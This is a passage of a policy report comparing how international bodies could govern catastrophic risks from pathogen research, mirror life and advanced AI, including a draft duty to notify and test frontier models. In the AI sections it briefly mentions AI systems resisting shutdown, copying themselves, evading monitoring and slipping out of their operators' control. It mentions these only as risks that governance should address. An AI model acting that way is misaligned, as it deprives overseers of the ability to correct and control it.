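The convention does not define "use". Wilson argued that it includes laboratory experiments, because the Cartagena Protocol, a later treaty under the same convention, uses the term "contained use" for work inside a closed facility. This reading is sensible, but the duty applies only "as far as possible and appropriate", and the article sets no standards for containment, training or monitoring. The article is also easier to apply to a flu virus that kills wild birds than to one that infects only people, because the convention mainly aims to protect biodiversity.

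The Cartagena Protocol is more detailed but mostly concerns trade. Before a country first exports a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as a seed, the importing country must assess the risk and consent. Organisms going to a contained laboratory are exempt from this procedure if they meet the importing country's standards.

Article 2 of the protocol requires parties to ensure that the development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release of modified organisms are carried out in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity, taking human health into account. Wilson attributed this list to Article 4 and quoted it as beginning with "transboundary", a word that does not appear in Article 2. He probably went too far in concluding that the protocol covers only activities that cross borders, and so misses a virus that stays in one laboratory.

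The protocol therefore seems to impose a general duty that applies inside laboratories. His other objections are stronger. Each country decides which risks are acceptable, and a country that accepts too much risk faces no serious penalty. The United States is still not a party to either treaty.

WHO's guidance is much more practical. Its laboratory manual, last revised in 2020, explains how to match precautions to the risk of each piece of work, and its 2024 guidance on laboratory security covers theft and misuse. The World Health Assembly urged members to improve laboratory safety in 2005 and again in 2024. None of this is binding, but countries can copy it into national law, and it gives inspectors specific standards to check against. A worldwide duty to license high-containment laboratories would fill the gap between these detailed but voluntary standards and the vague treaty duties.

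### When a pathogen escapes

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories by accident. Baum and Wilson mention foot-and-mouth disease, which apparently escaped through a leaking pipe in Britain in 2007, and several laboratory infections with SARS in 2003. In 2004, researchers infected with SARS at a laboratory in Beijing passed it on to other people. Nine people fell ill and one died.

Foot-and-mouth disease harms livestock but very rarely infects people, so governments report it to the World Organisation for Animal Health. WHO would have had little to do with the British accident, even if the virus had destroyed herds across a continent.

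The Cartagena Protocol requires a government to notify potentially affected states if a modified organism may accidentally cross a border. Wilson objected that notification comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. It does come too late to prevent the release, but a few days' warning could still allow other countries to find and isolate the first cases.

A supplementary protocol on liability had only two of the 40 ratifications it needed when Wilson wrote, but it took effect in March 2018. Under it, whoever controls a modified organism must deal with any damage it causes, and must act in advance if damage is sufficiently likely. Wilson doubted that this would cover catastrophes, because they are very unlikely in any one experiment. Liability can encourage a laboratory to be careful, but no laboratory could pay for the damage if millions of people died.

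### Reporting the outbreak

The law is strongest once people begin to fall ill. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours. It asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

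If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. Governments must always report some diseases, including smallpox, SARS and human infection with a new type of flu. These rules apply whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

These duties start with a health event. If a containment filter fails or a vial goes missing but nobody is ill, the Regulations do not clearly require a report. With a contagious virus, a warning could do the most good at this stage.

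### When nobody knows where an outbreak came from

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but no international body could investigate on site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and scientists who visited the city confirmed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

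Existing health and weapons systems might not fully cover an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. WHO can study how a disease began, but it has no right of entry, and after the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion it is unlikely to have the authority to rule on whether a state broke the law on weapons. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at any member state's request, without a Security Council vote, through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987. The mechanism has a list of experts and laboratories offered by governments, but no permanent inspectors. The UN has used it only for chemical allegations, most recently in Syria in 2013.

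The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism can investigate only after an allegation that a biological weapon has been used. A government facing an unexplained outbreak may have no evidence for such an allegation, or may not want to accuse a powerful neighbour. A laboratory accident would not qualify unless someone believed it was an attack. Evidence is lost during any delay, as patients recover, laboratories discard samples and witnesses forget.

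COVID-19 showed how little WHO can do if a government withholds evidence. In 2021, WHO set up a permanent scientific group to study the origins of new pathogens. The group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group requested.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, has proposed a "joint assessment mechanism" in the UN Secretary-General's office for outbreaks whose source is unclear. It would bring together health and security experts and could begin work without an accusation. In 2020 Kazakhstan made a more ambitious proposal for an international agency for biological safety that would answer to the Security Council. This would give the subject a permanent institution but expose it to the veto.

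NTI's design fits the problem better because governments would not have to settle the cause before choosing an investigator. But a government could still refuse entry, as it can with WHO. Bringing the two kinds of inquiry closer together could also lead governments to report outbreaks later or admit fewer foreign experts, if they think health workers are collecting evidence for a weapons case.

To limit this danger, WHO could treat patients and control the outbreak while a separate team investigates the source. The two would need to agree beforehand on how to preserve and share samples. Since 2011, WHO has had an agreement to give the Secretary-General's Mechanism technical support, and negotiators could extend that agreement to cases where no one has alleged weapons use.

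### The talks to strengthen the weapons ban

In December 2022, the BWC's parties set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification. Every decision requires consensus. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a standing process for reviewing new science, another for helping countries with training and equipment, and three more staff for the support unit. Standards for laboratory safety would remain voluntary.

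The October 2025 draft proposed only another working group on verification. The group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate suspected breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation, and would report to the review conference due in 2032. If governments then took as long as they did over the mercury treaty, inspections would have no legal basis until about 2041. A special conference could bring the date forward. Meyer has also suggested that the 2027 review conference might put some measures into effect immediately.

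Governments did not adopt the draft in 2025. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, blames procedural deadlock. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure at their annual meeting that December. The meeting was scheduled for three days but ended after one.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but each agreed paragraph depends on agreement to the whole report, and the remaining ones include the hardest. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also questioned whether verification measures could be "legally-binding". President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI system for verifying the convention,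 so the United States apparently wants some form of verification, though perhaps not a treaty on it.

The oldest dispute is over trade. Countries that export biological equipment want to decide for themselves whether a sale could help someone make weapons, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also calls this issue deeply contested. The dispute resembles the argument over vaccines in WHO's pandemic talks, because in both, poorer countries want something in return for accepting controls.

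The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, had warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

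Some delegates have privately discussed moving the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol would be a natural basis for investigating alleged attacks, and it has no clause on trade and assistance for states to dispute. But it does not ban developing or possessing the weapons, so it could replace only part of the BWC.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of the amino acids in its proteins and one form of the sugar in its DNA. Mirror life, which nobody can make yet, would be an organism built from the opposite forms.

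In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Few natural predators could eat them, so they might also spread unchecked in the environment. The scientists thought making such bacteria would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Others worry that restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror molecules, which might serve as long-lasting drugs. The 38 scientists did not propose stopping that research, since an isolated molecule cannot reproduce.

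The main international response came in 2025, when UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Its advice is not binding, and governments have not adopted a binding international rule.

Existing treaties would only partly cover mirror bacteria. The BWC would forbid them as weapons but allow scientists to make them for basic research. The Convention on Biological Diversity fits mirror bacteria better than it fits most human viruses, because they also threaten wild plants and animals. It requires its parties to manage modified organisms, probably including mirror cells, but does not ban them.

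A ban on mirror bacteria should be easier to negotiate than general rules on risky research. No industry depends on them, no country has them, and the danger does not depend on the maker's intentions. Governments could therefore forbid their creation without first agreeing on how to tell peaceful work from weapons work. The parties to the biodiversity convention could start with a non-binding request, as they did for geoengineering in 2010, though the United States would again be absent.

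### What WHO could take on

WHO already runs the system for outbreaks, and could extend it to accidental releases by requiring governments to report serious laboratory accidents before anyone falls ill. It is also the strongest candidate to host binding rules on laboratory safety for pathogens that infect people. Those rules could also cover whether an experiment goes ahead, if they required independent review of certain types of experiment. In 2011, such a rule would have required the Dutch and American governments to examine the H5N1 experiments before they began.

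The rules would apply whatever the purpose of the work, so inspectors might come across a weapons programme, for example in an unlicensed laboratory. But searching for one, or judging what a government intended, is a task for the BWC's parties, and investigating an alleged attack is a task for the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Neither currently has the staff to do this well.

DNA screening involves both security and health. Its main aim is to stop criminals and terrorists, but deciding which sequences are dangerous takes expertise in disease. Governments could agree on the duty to screen in a separate treaty, or persuade the Security Council to add it to resolution 1540. In either case, WHO could advise on the list of dangerous sequences.

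Membership complicates this division because the United States belongs to the BWC but no longer takes part in WHO. American laboratories would be outside any new WHO rules unless the United States chose to join them. Moving laboratory safety to the BWC would include the United States in the negotiations, along with Russia and China, but it would also let any of the 189 parties block the rules.

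## Advanced AI: what existing bodies cover and miss

Governments have endorsed many international texts on AI, but most are voluntary. No worldwide agreement requires a company to test a powerful model before releasing it or to tell other countries that the model exists.

The two kinds of catastrophe that matter most here are mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do great harm, for example to design a pathogen or attack power grids. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

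Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not delay preventing irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Governments disagree about how much weight precaution deserves, as they did over geoengineering at UNEP. Even if the argument is right, negotiators would still need a forum to write rules on which models governments should test and what to do about a bad result, because a general duty to act doesn't specify either.

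| Text or forum | Who takes part | Binding? | Closest provision on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states adopted it | No | People make the final decision on matters of life and death |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | 47 adherents in May 2024 | No | People can override or shut down harmful systems |
| G7 code of conduct, with OECD reporting | Developers that volunteer | No | Developers test for help with weapons and for self-copying |
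| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; 163 delegations | No | Assessment and discussion only |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | European and other states | Yes, for its parties | Governments assess risks to human rights and democracy |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Parties to a treaty on conventional weapons | Undecided | Limits on weapons that choose their own targets |

### UNESCO's Recommendation

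UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the widest support of any detailed text on AI. All 193 of UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted it by acclamation in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time.

Governments apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and its first paragraph limits it to ethical issues within UNESCO's mandate. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to dismantling, and 11 areas of policy, including data, gender, education and health. Several provisions bear on catastrophic risk:

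- People should make the final decision where the effects could be irreversible or a matter of life and death.
- Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary.
- Governments should work with researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- States and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety".
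- Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or company always remains responsible.

The call for testable standards would be the most useful to treaty negotiators, because UNESCO's members have already agreed that such standards should exist and that international organisations should help write them. But the Recommendation does not set a level of safety or choose a test. The provision on life-and-death decisions discourages people from handing such decisions to machines. It does not address loss of control, in which a system would make decisions that nobody had handed to it.

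UNESCO offers governments two tools. One measures how ready a country is to govern AI, based on factors such as its laws and skills, and the other assesses the ethical effects of a particular system. Governments monitor their own policies in whatever way suits their circumstances, so a country could report an excellent ethics policy even if nobody had tested its most dangerous model.

### The OECD AI Principles

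The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow it.

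Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, as Brazil and Singapore have. According to the OECD (2024), the Recommendation had 47 adherents in May 2024, including the European Union. China was not among them. However, in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

In 2024, the OECD's members added wording to its AI Principles that comes closer to addressing loss of control. Under the new wording, there should be mechanisms, where appropriate, to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The members also added intentional misuse to the risks that safeguards should address. The G20 gave the principles its support in 2019, before these additions.

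The shutdown provision assumes that an effective mechanism is available, but sets no test for whether the mechanism would work on a system that resisted being switched off. The Recommendation also does not mention weapons or mass casualties, so the same general words apply to using a model to make a pathogen and using it to write spam.

The OECD's digital policy committee must report to the organisation's council on how governments are using the Recommendation. The next report is due by May 2029, five years after the Recommendation was last revised, and later ones are due at least every ten years. While preparing the previous report, the OECD (2024) asked adhering governments what they saw as the top risks of advanced AI. The committee concluded that these governments were putting the Recommendation into practice. This reporting is a much lighter check than the OECD's reviews on bribery.

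The OECD's experts have gone further than its member governments. *AI Watch*, a guide to AI rules by the law firm White & Case, mentions a November 2024 policy paper in which the OECD called on governments to act early on future risks. In the paper, experts listed ten priority risks, including inadequate methods for aligning AI with human preferences, and races in which developers neglect safety. The paper does not commit governments to any action.

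### Reports from AI developers

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems for dangers including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code therefore deals with catastrophic risks more directly than the UNESCO and OECD recommendations do.

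The OECD runs the reporting system for the code. In February 2025, it launched a questionnaire about how developers identify risks, protect their models from theft, respond to incidents and organise oversight. It publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sent reports in the first round that spring. The OECD has also proposed a common format for reporting incidents in which an AI system causes harm.

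This gives the OECD experience working with the companies a treaty would need to cover. But each company decides whether to take part and what to disclose, and the OECD does not check the answers against the company's records. The reports also describe general procedures, so other governments would not learn from them that a particular dangerous model was about to appear.

### AI in health and the environment

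WHO published ethical principles for AI in health care in 2021 and advice for regulators of medical AI in 2023. In January 2024, it issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can process several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommended that governments require independent audits once hospitals and others use such a model on a large scale.

WHO's AI guidance covers only health care, but its staff already advise on dangerous biological research. In a general safety test, they could help judge whether a model's answers would make it easier to create a pathogen. They have no comparable background for judging whether a model would evade its operators.

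UNEP has studied the electricity, water and minerals that AI consumes. In 2024, it recommended standard ways of measuring these effects, and the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI in December 2025. This work might indirectly help a safety treaty, because training a very large model takes a lot of electricity, and inspectors could look for unusual demand. But electricity use is a poor indicator of whether the resulting model is dangerous.

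### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology. As a result, the General Assembly in August 2025 set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. The panel's preliminary report, published a week before the governments met, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel also found more than 40 types of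 AI governance instrument and concluded that governance was largely voluntary and concentrated within companies.

The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. Its next annual report will inform the second meeting of governments, according to the United Nations. A treaty body could use these reports when setting or revising technical rules, as climate negotiators use assessments by the UN's climate panel. However, annual reports would be too infrequent for deciding whether a company should release a particular model next month.

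The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its joint secretariat consists of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies), UNESCO, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the UN Secretary-General's executive office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first session, so UNESCO already does some of the work a treaty host would do on AI.

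The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was open to all 193 UN members. It had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At least 30 members sent no delegation, though Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, consider the absence of the United States impossible to ignore.

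Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments' first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop or regulate AI. Governments would be the ones voting on a treaty, so a proposal that offered poorer countries only safety rules might have difficulty winning support.

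On the eve of the Dialogue, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) presented the avoidance of such harm as part of the meeting's central question. It is much less prominent in the result. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

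1. AI could greatly help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity, instead of only gaining access to it.
2. Large gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

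None of these is specifically about catastrophic risk, and none would restrict an AI model. The Dialogue did not produce a treaty or open negotiations on one.

Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN lacks the authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate harms that researchers have documented from questions that need more debate, and to press for mandatory disclosure and "enforceable red lines" for those harms. Chatham House hopes for a more modest "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested agreeing on a minimum by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

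Chatham House's approach is more realistic for the next few years, and treaty negotiators could later use the shared terms. But Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, where companies develop most of the strongest models. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The Council of Europe's convention

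The Council of Europe adopted the first international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the treaty when it opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

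Negotiators secured broad support partly by leaving out difficult subjects:

- **Defence.** National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the treaty when it uses AI to protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law.
- **Research.** The treaty does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
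- **Private companies.** Each government can either apply the treaty's rules to companies or choose other suitable measures.

The exclusion for research is the treaty's biggest weakness as a safeguard against catastrophe. A company could spend months training and studying a dangerous model before the treaty clearly applied. A lawyer could argue that testing a model capable of mass harm threatens the right to life and so falls within an exception to the exclusion, but governments that want outside evaluators to see a model before release would be wise to make that access a clear duty.

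### Autonomous weapons and the US-China talks

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to prepare a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

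These talks cover part of the disarmament problem, which the specialised agencies cannot take on. They probably would not cover a general-purpose model that a company sells for office work and a customer then uses to plan an attack.

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the American government rejected centralised global governance of AI. A year later, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

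Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

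The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. The two governments could extend it beyond accident reports to include warnings about dangerous models. But other countries would have no right to the information, and either government could stop using the channel without breaking a treaty.

### A draft duty to notify and evaluate

Suppose that governments wanted to agree on the following duty:

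1. A developer that plans to release a model above an agreed threshold tells its government at least 60 days in advance.
2. An evaluator independent of the developer tests whether the model could help someone cause mass casualties, and whether its operators can reliably correct it and shut it down.
3. The government sends a summary of the results to the treaty's secretariat, which shares it with the other parties. The summary leaves out details that would help an attacker.

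The duty does not require a government to block a release, a requirement that would be much harder to negotiate. The duty would still give other countries time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the model could attack. A government would also be embarrassed to allow the release of a model that had failed its tests.

"Release" needs a careful definition. A company could use a new model internally for months, perhaps to write software or help develop the next model, and could lose control of it during that time. Negotiators could count extensive internal use as a release.

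The EU's AI Act already imposes a similar duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations in training. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any serious risks. The law applies to models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the law, which would take much longer, but the European Parliament and member governments can object.

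### Why a threshold in computing power dates quickly

The easiest way to decide which models the duty covers is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers can estimate that figure before training starts, and a single number leaves fairly little room for argument. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This works only as long as dangerous models need that much computing power.

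*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed internal data on how the company trains its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in training methods.

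Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported the Californian law. By June 2026, less than a year after the law passed, it was recommending 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice somewhat more credible.

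*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the figures bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. If dangerous models can come from smaller centres, inspectors have many more places to watch. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the largest may well exceed 10²⁶. A high threshold might therefore still catch the largest models while missing others nearly as capable.

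A fixed computing threshold in a treaty could be out of date before the treaty enters into force. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every six months. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations when negotiations open would need a tenth of that after about 20 months, and fewer than 10²¹ operations after eight and a half years, the time the mercury treaty took to enter into force. A threshold fixed at the start would by then be more than 100,000 times too high.

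Negotiators could choose a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Radar Digital reports some of his evidence: three versions of Claude had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries safety risks.

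AI models' loss can also improve faster than their measured abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured abilities have not sped up to match.

Anthropic would instead combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new models. Independent evaluators would have access to each company's internal work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, and announced plans to bring in outside evaluators.

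Testing a model's abilities indicates how dangerous it is better than measuring computing power does, but testing costs much more and is possible only once the model exists. The draft duty could use both, with a fairly low threshold in computing power triggering notification and test results determining how much further scrutiny a model received. The treaty's parties would need to update the threshold and the tests often, perhaps every few months.

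### Testing the four bodies

| | WHO | UNESCO | OECD | UNEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for the duty | Health effects only | Arguable, through science and ethics | Good, through technology policy | Environmental effects only |
| United States | Does not take part | Leaves on 31 December 2026 | Member | Member |
| China | Member | Member | Not a member | Member |
| Relevant expertise | Medical AI, pathogens | Ethics, national AI policies | AI policy, company reports, common test methods | Energy and materials |
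| Regular route for revising its own rules | Yearly Health Assembly | General Conference every two years | Council, at any time, by consensus | Environment Assembly every two years, without binding force |

WHO lacks the mandate to create a general duty. It could not use its opt-out regulations to do so either, because these are limited to five subjects, none of which covers AI models. The absence of the US from WHO would be a serious problem even if the mandate were wider.

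UNEP includes both leading AI powers, and the General Assembly could extend its mandate by resolution. UNEP would still lack almost everything else it needed for the role, including staff who understood AI models. If the General Assembly wanted every UN member in the talks, it could more easily call a conference itself than prepare an environmental body to run one on AI.

The OECD has shown that it can revise a text quickly. Its digital policy committee approved a new definition of "AI system" on 16 October 2023, partly to cover systems that generate text and images, and the council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. Experts had prepared the change beforehand, however. The definition was also part of a non-binding text, and members may be slower to agree on a numerical threshold that affects their own companies. If the threshold were in a treaty open to China, the OECD's council could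 not change it alone, because the decision would belong to all the treaty's parties.

UNESCO's General Conference meets far too rarely to keep an AI threshold up to date. At the hypothetical rate of progress above, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall sixteenfold between sessions. However, negotiators could put the threshold in an annex and give it the same quick amendment procedure that UNESCO's anti-doping convention uses for its list of banned drugs. The speed of revision therefore depends more on how they write the treaty than on which body hosts it.

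Expertise is harder to write into a treaty. None of the four bodies employs a team that routinely tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Most people with this experience work for AI companies, specialised research groups or government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so a host would have to borrow them. It would need strong security too, because a detailed report on how a model could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous.

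No single UN agency has all the necessary skills either. The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), which more than 40 UN bodies helped prepare, recommends a network of organisations and offers no single model for all AI. It suggests learning from the inspections and certificates used in aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, but warns that AI is more decentralised than these fields. The paper acknowledges that new international law develops more slowly than the technology.

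### Building on UNESCO

UNESCO's best argument is that nearly every government has already accepted its text. Its members have endorsed testing before release and called for measurable safety standards, so supporters could present the draft duty as a way to carry out an existing decision. Developing countries have an equal vote, and UNESCO could combine safety rules with the help that governments asked for before the Global Dialogue. It has also coordinated the Dialogue's work with the ITU, whose technical standards staff could supply some of the expertise UNESCO lacks.

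Government support for the Recommendation is weaker than it looks, since the text is voluntary and limited to UNESCO's mandate. Some governments may have accepted it because it would not bind them. A treaty would reopen every provision that governments had found easy to approve. The Recommendation is also broad, so delegates could reasonably ask why a treaty should cover rare catastrophes but leave out discrimination, jobs or children's safety. Adding those subjects would attract more support but probably lengthen the talks.

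UNESCO would also have to start without the United States. It could invite non-members to negotiate and join, but the American government is leaving partly because it objects to the organisation's agenda. A treaty without the United States would miss many of the models the draft duty is meant to cover.

### Building on the OECD

The OECD has the better practical case. Its members include the United States and several countries essential to making advanced chips. It has collected safety reports from leading developers and can change its AI texts quickly. The draft duty could use the method in the OECD's agreement on chemical testing. Evaluators in each country could use common tests, and other governments could accept the results while deciding for themselves whether to allow the model. In July 2024, the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which includes India, and gave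 the group's non-OECD countries an equal place in that work.

Tests for AI are not yet as settled as those for chemicals. Two evaluators may get different results from the same model because one gives it better tools or writes better instructions. If governments accepted each other's results too early, a careless evaluation in one country could give all the others false confidence. The OECD could begin by having several institutes test the same model and compare their findings, before any government has to accept another's results.

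Each OECD member's veto is another weakness, because governments with large AI industries would have the strongest reason to use it. The OECD's economic purpose could also influence any treaty it hosted. Its Recommendation treats safety partly as a way to win public trust and encourage AI adoption. That approach works well for ordinary products but less well for a model that is both commercially attractive and extremely dangerous.

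The most serious objection is China's absence. A duty that covered only American and allied companies would leave out many capable models, and the companies it covered would complain that their Chinese competitors did not have to disclose information. The OECD could invite China to join the testing system, but China has never joined the one for chemicals, so an invitation alone would probably not be enough. An agreement in the US-China talks could make joining more attractive, since each government would want to know that the other's tests were as strict as its own.

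## One treaty or several, and hosts beyond the four

WHO has a good case for hosting a treaty on laboratory safety but almost none for hosting one on AI, and the OECD's position is close to the reverse. This matters most if governments want a single treaty for every dangerous technology. With separate treaties, they could choose a different host for each, including bodies other than the four.

### The case for a single treaty

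Wilson wanted one comprehensive treaty and rejected extending existing treaties piece by piece. He argued that existing treaties leave gaps, the technologies are merging, new dangers will appear, and uneven regulation drives dangerous work to countries with lax rules.

Existing treaties do leave gaps. Wilson added that amending them would be a poor way to fill those gaps, because governments wrote the biodiversity and biological weapons conventions for other purposes and would have to change them fundamentally. The gaps are a reason to write new rules, but those rules could go into one treaty or several. The gaps also differ in kind, since pathogens already fall under half a dozen instruments that need better standards and checks, while AI has hardly any binding rules that apply worldwide.

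Wilson expected the boundaries between technologies to blur. He imagined a weapon that carried a lethal engineered organism inside a nanoparticle and released it on detecting certain genes in the victim. He also imagined an AI that invented new biological techniques. Something similar has begun, since researchers have reportedly used AI to design viruses. Even so, a danger that combines technologies does not need a single treaty covering all of them. Someone who designs a virus with AI must still obtain the DNA and grow the virus somewhere, so a rule on laboratories would apply whether a person or a computer produced the design.

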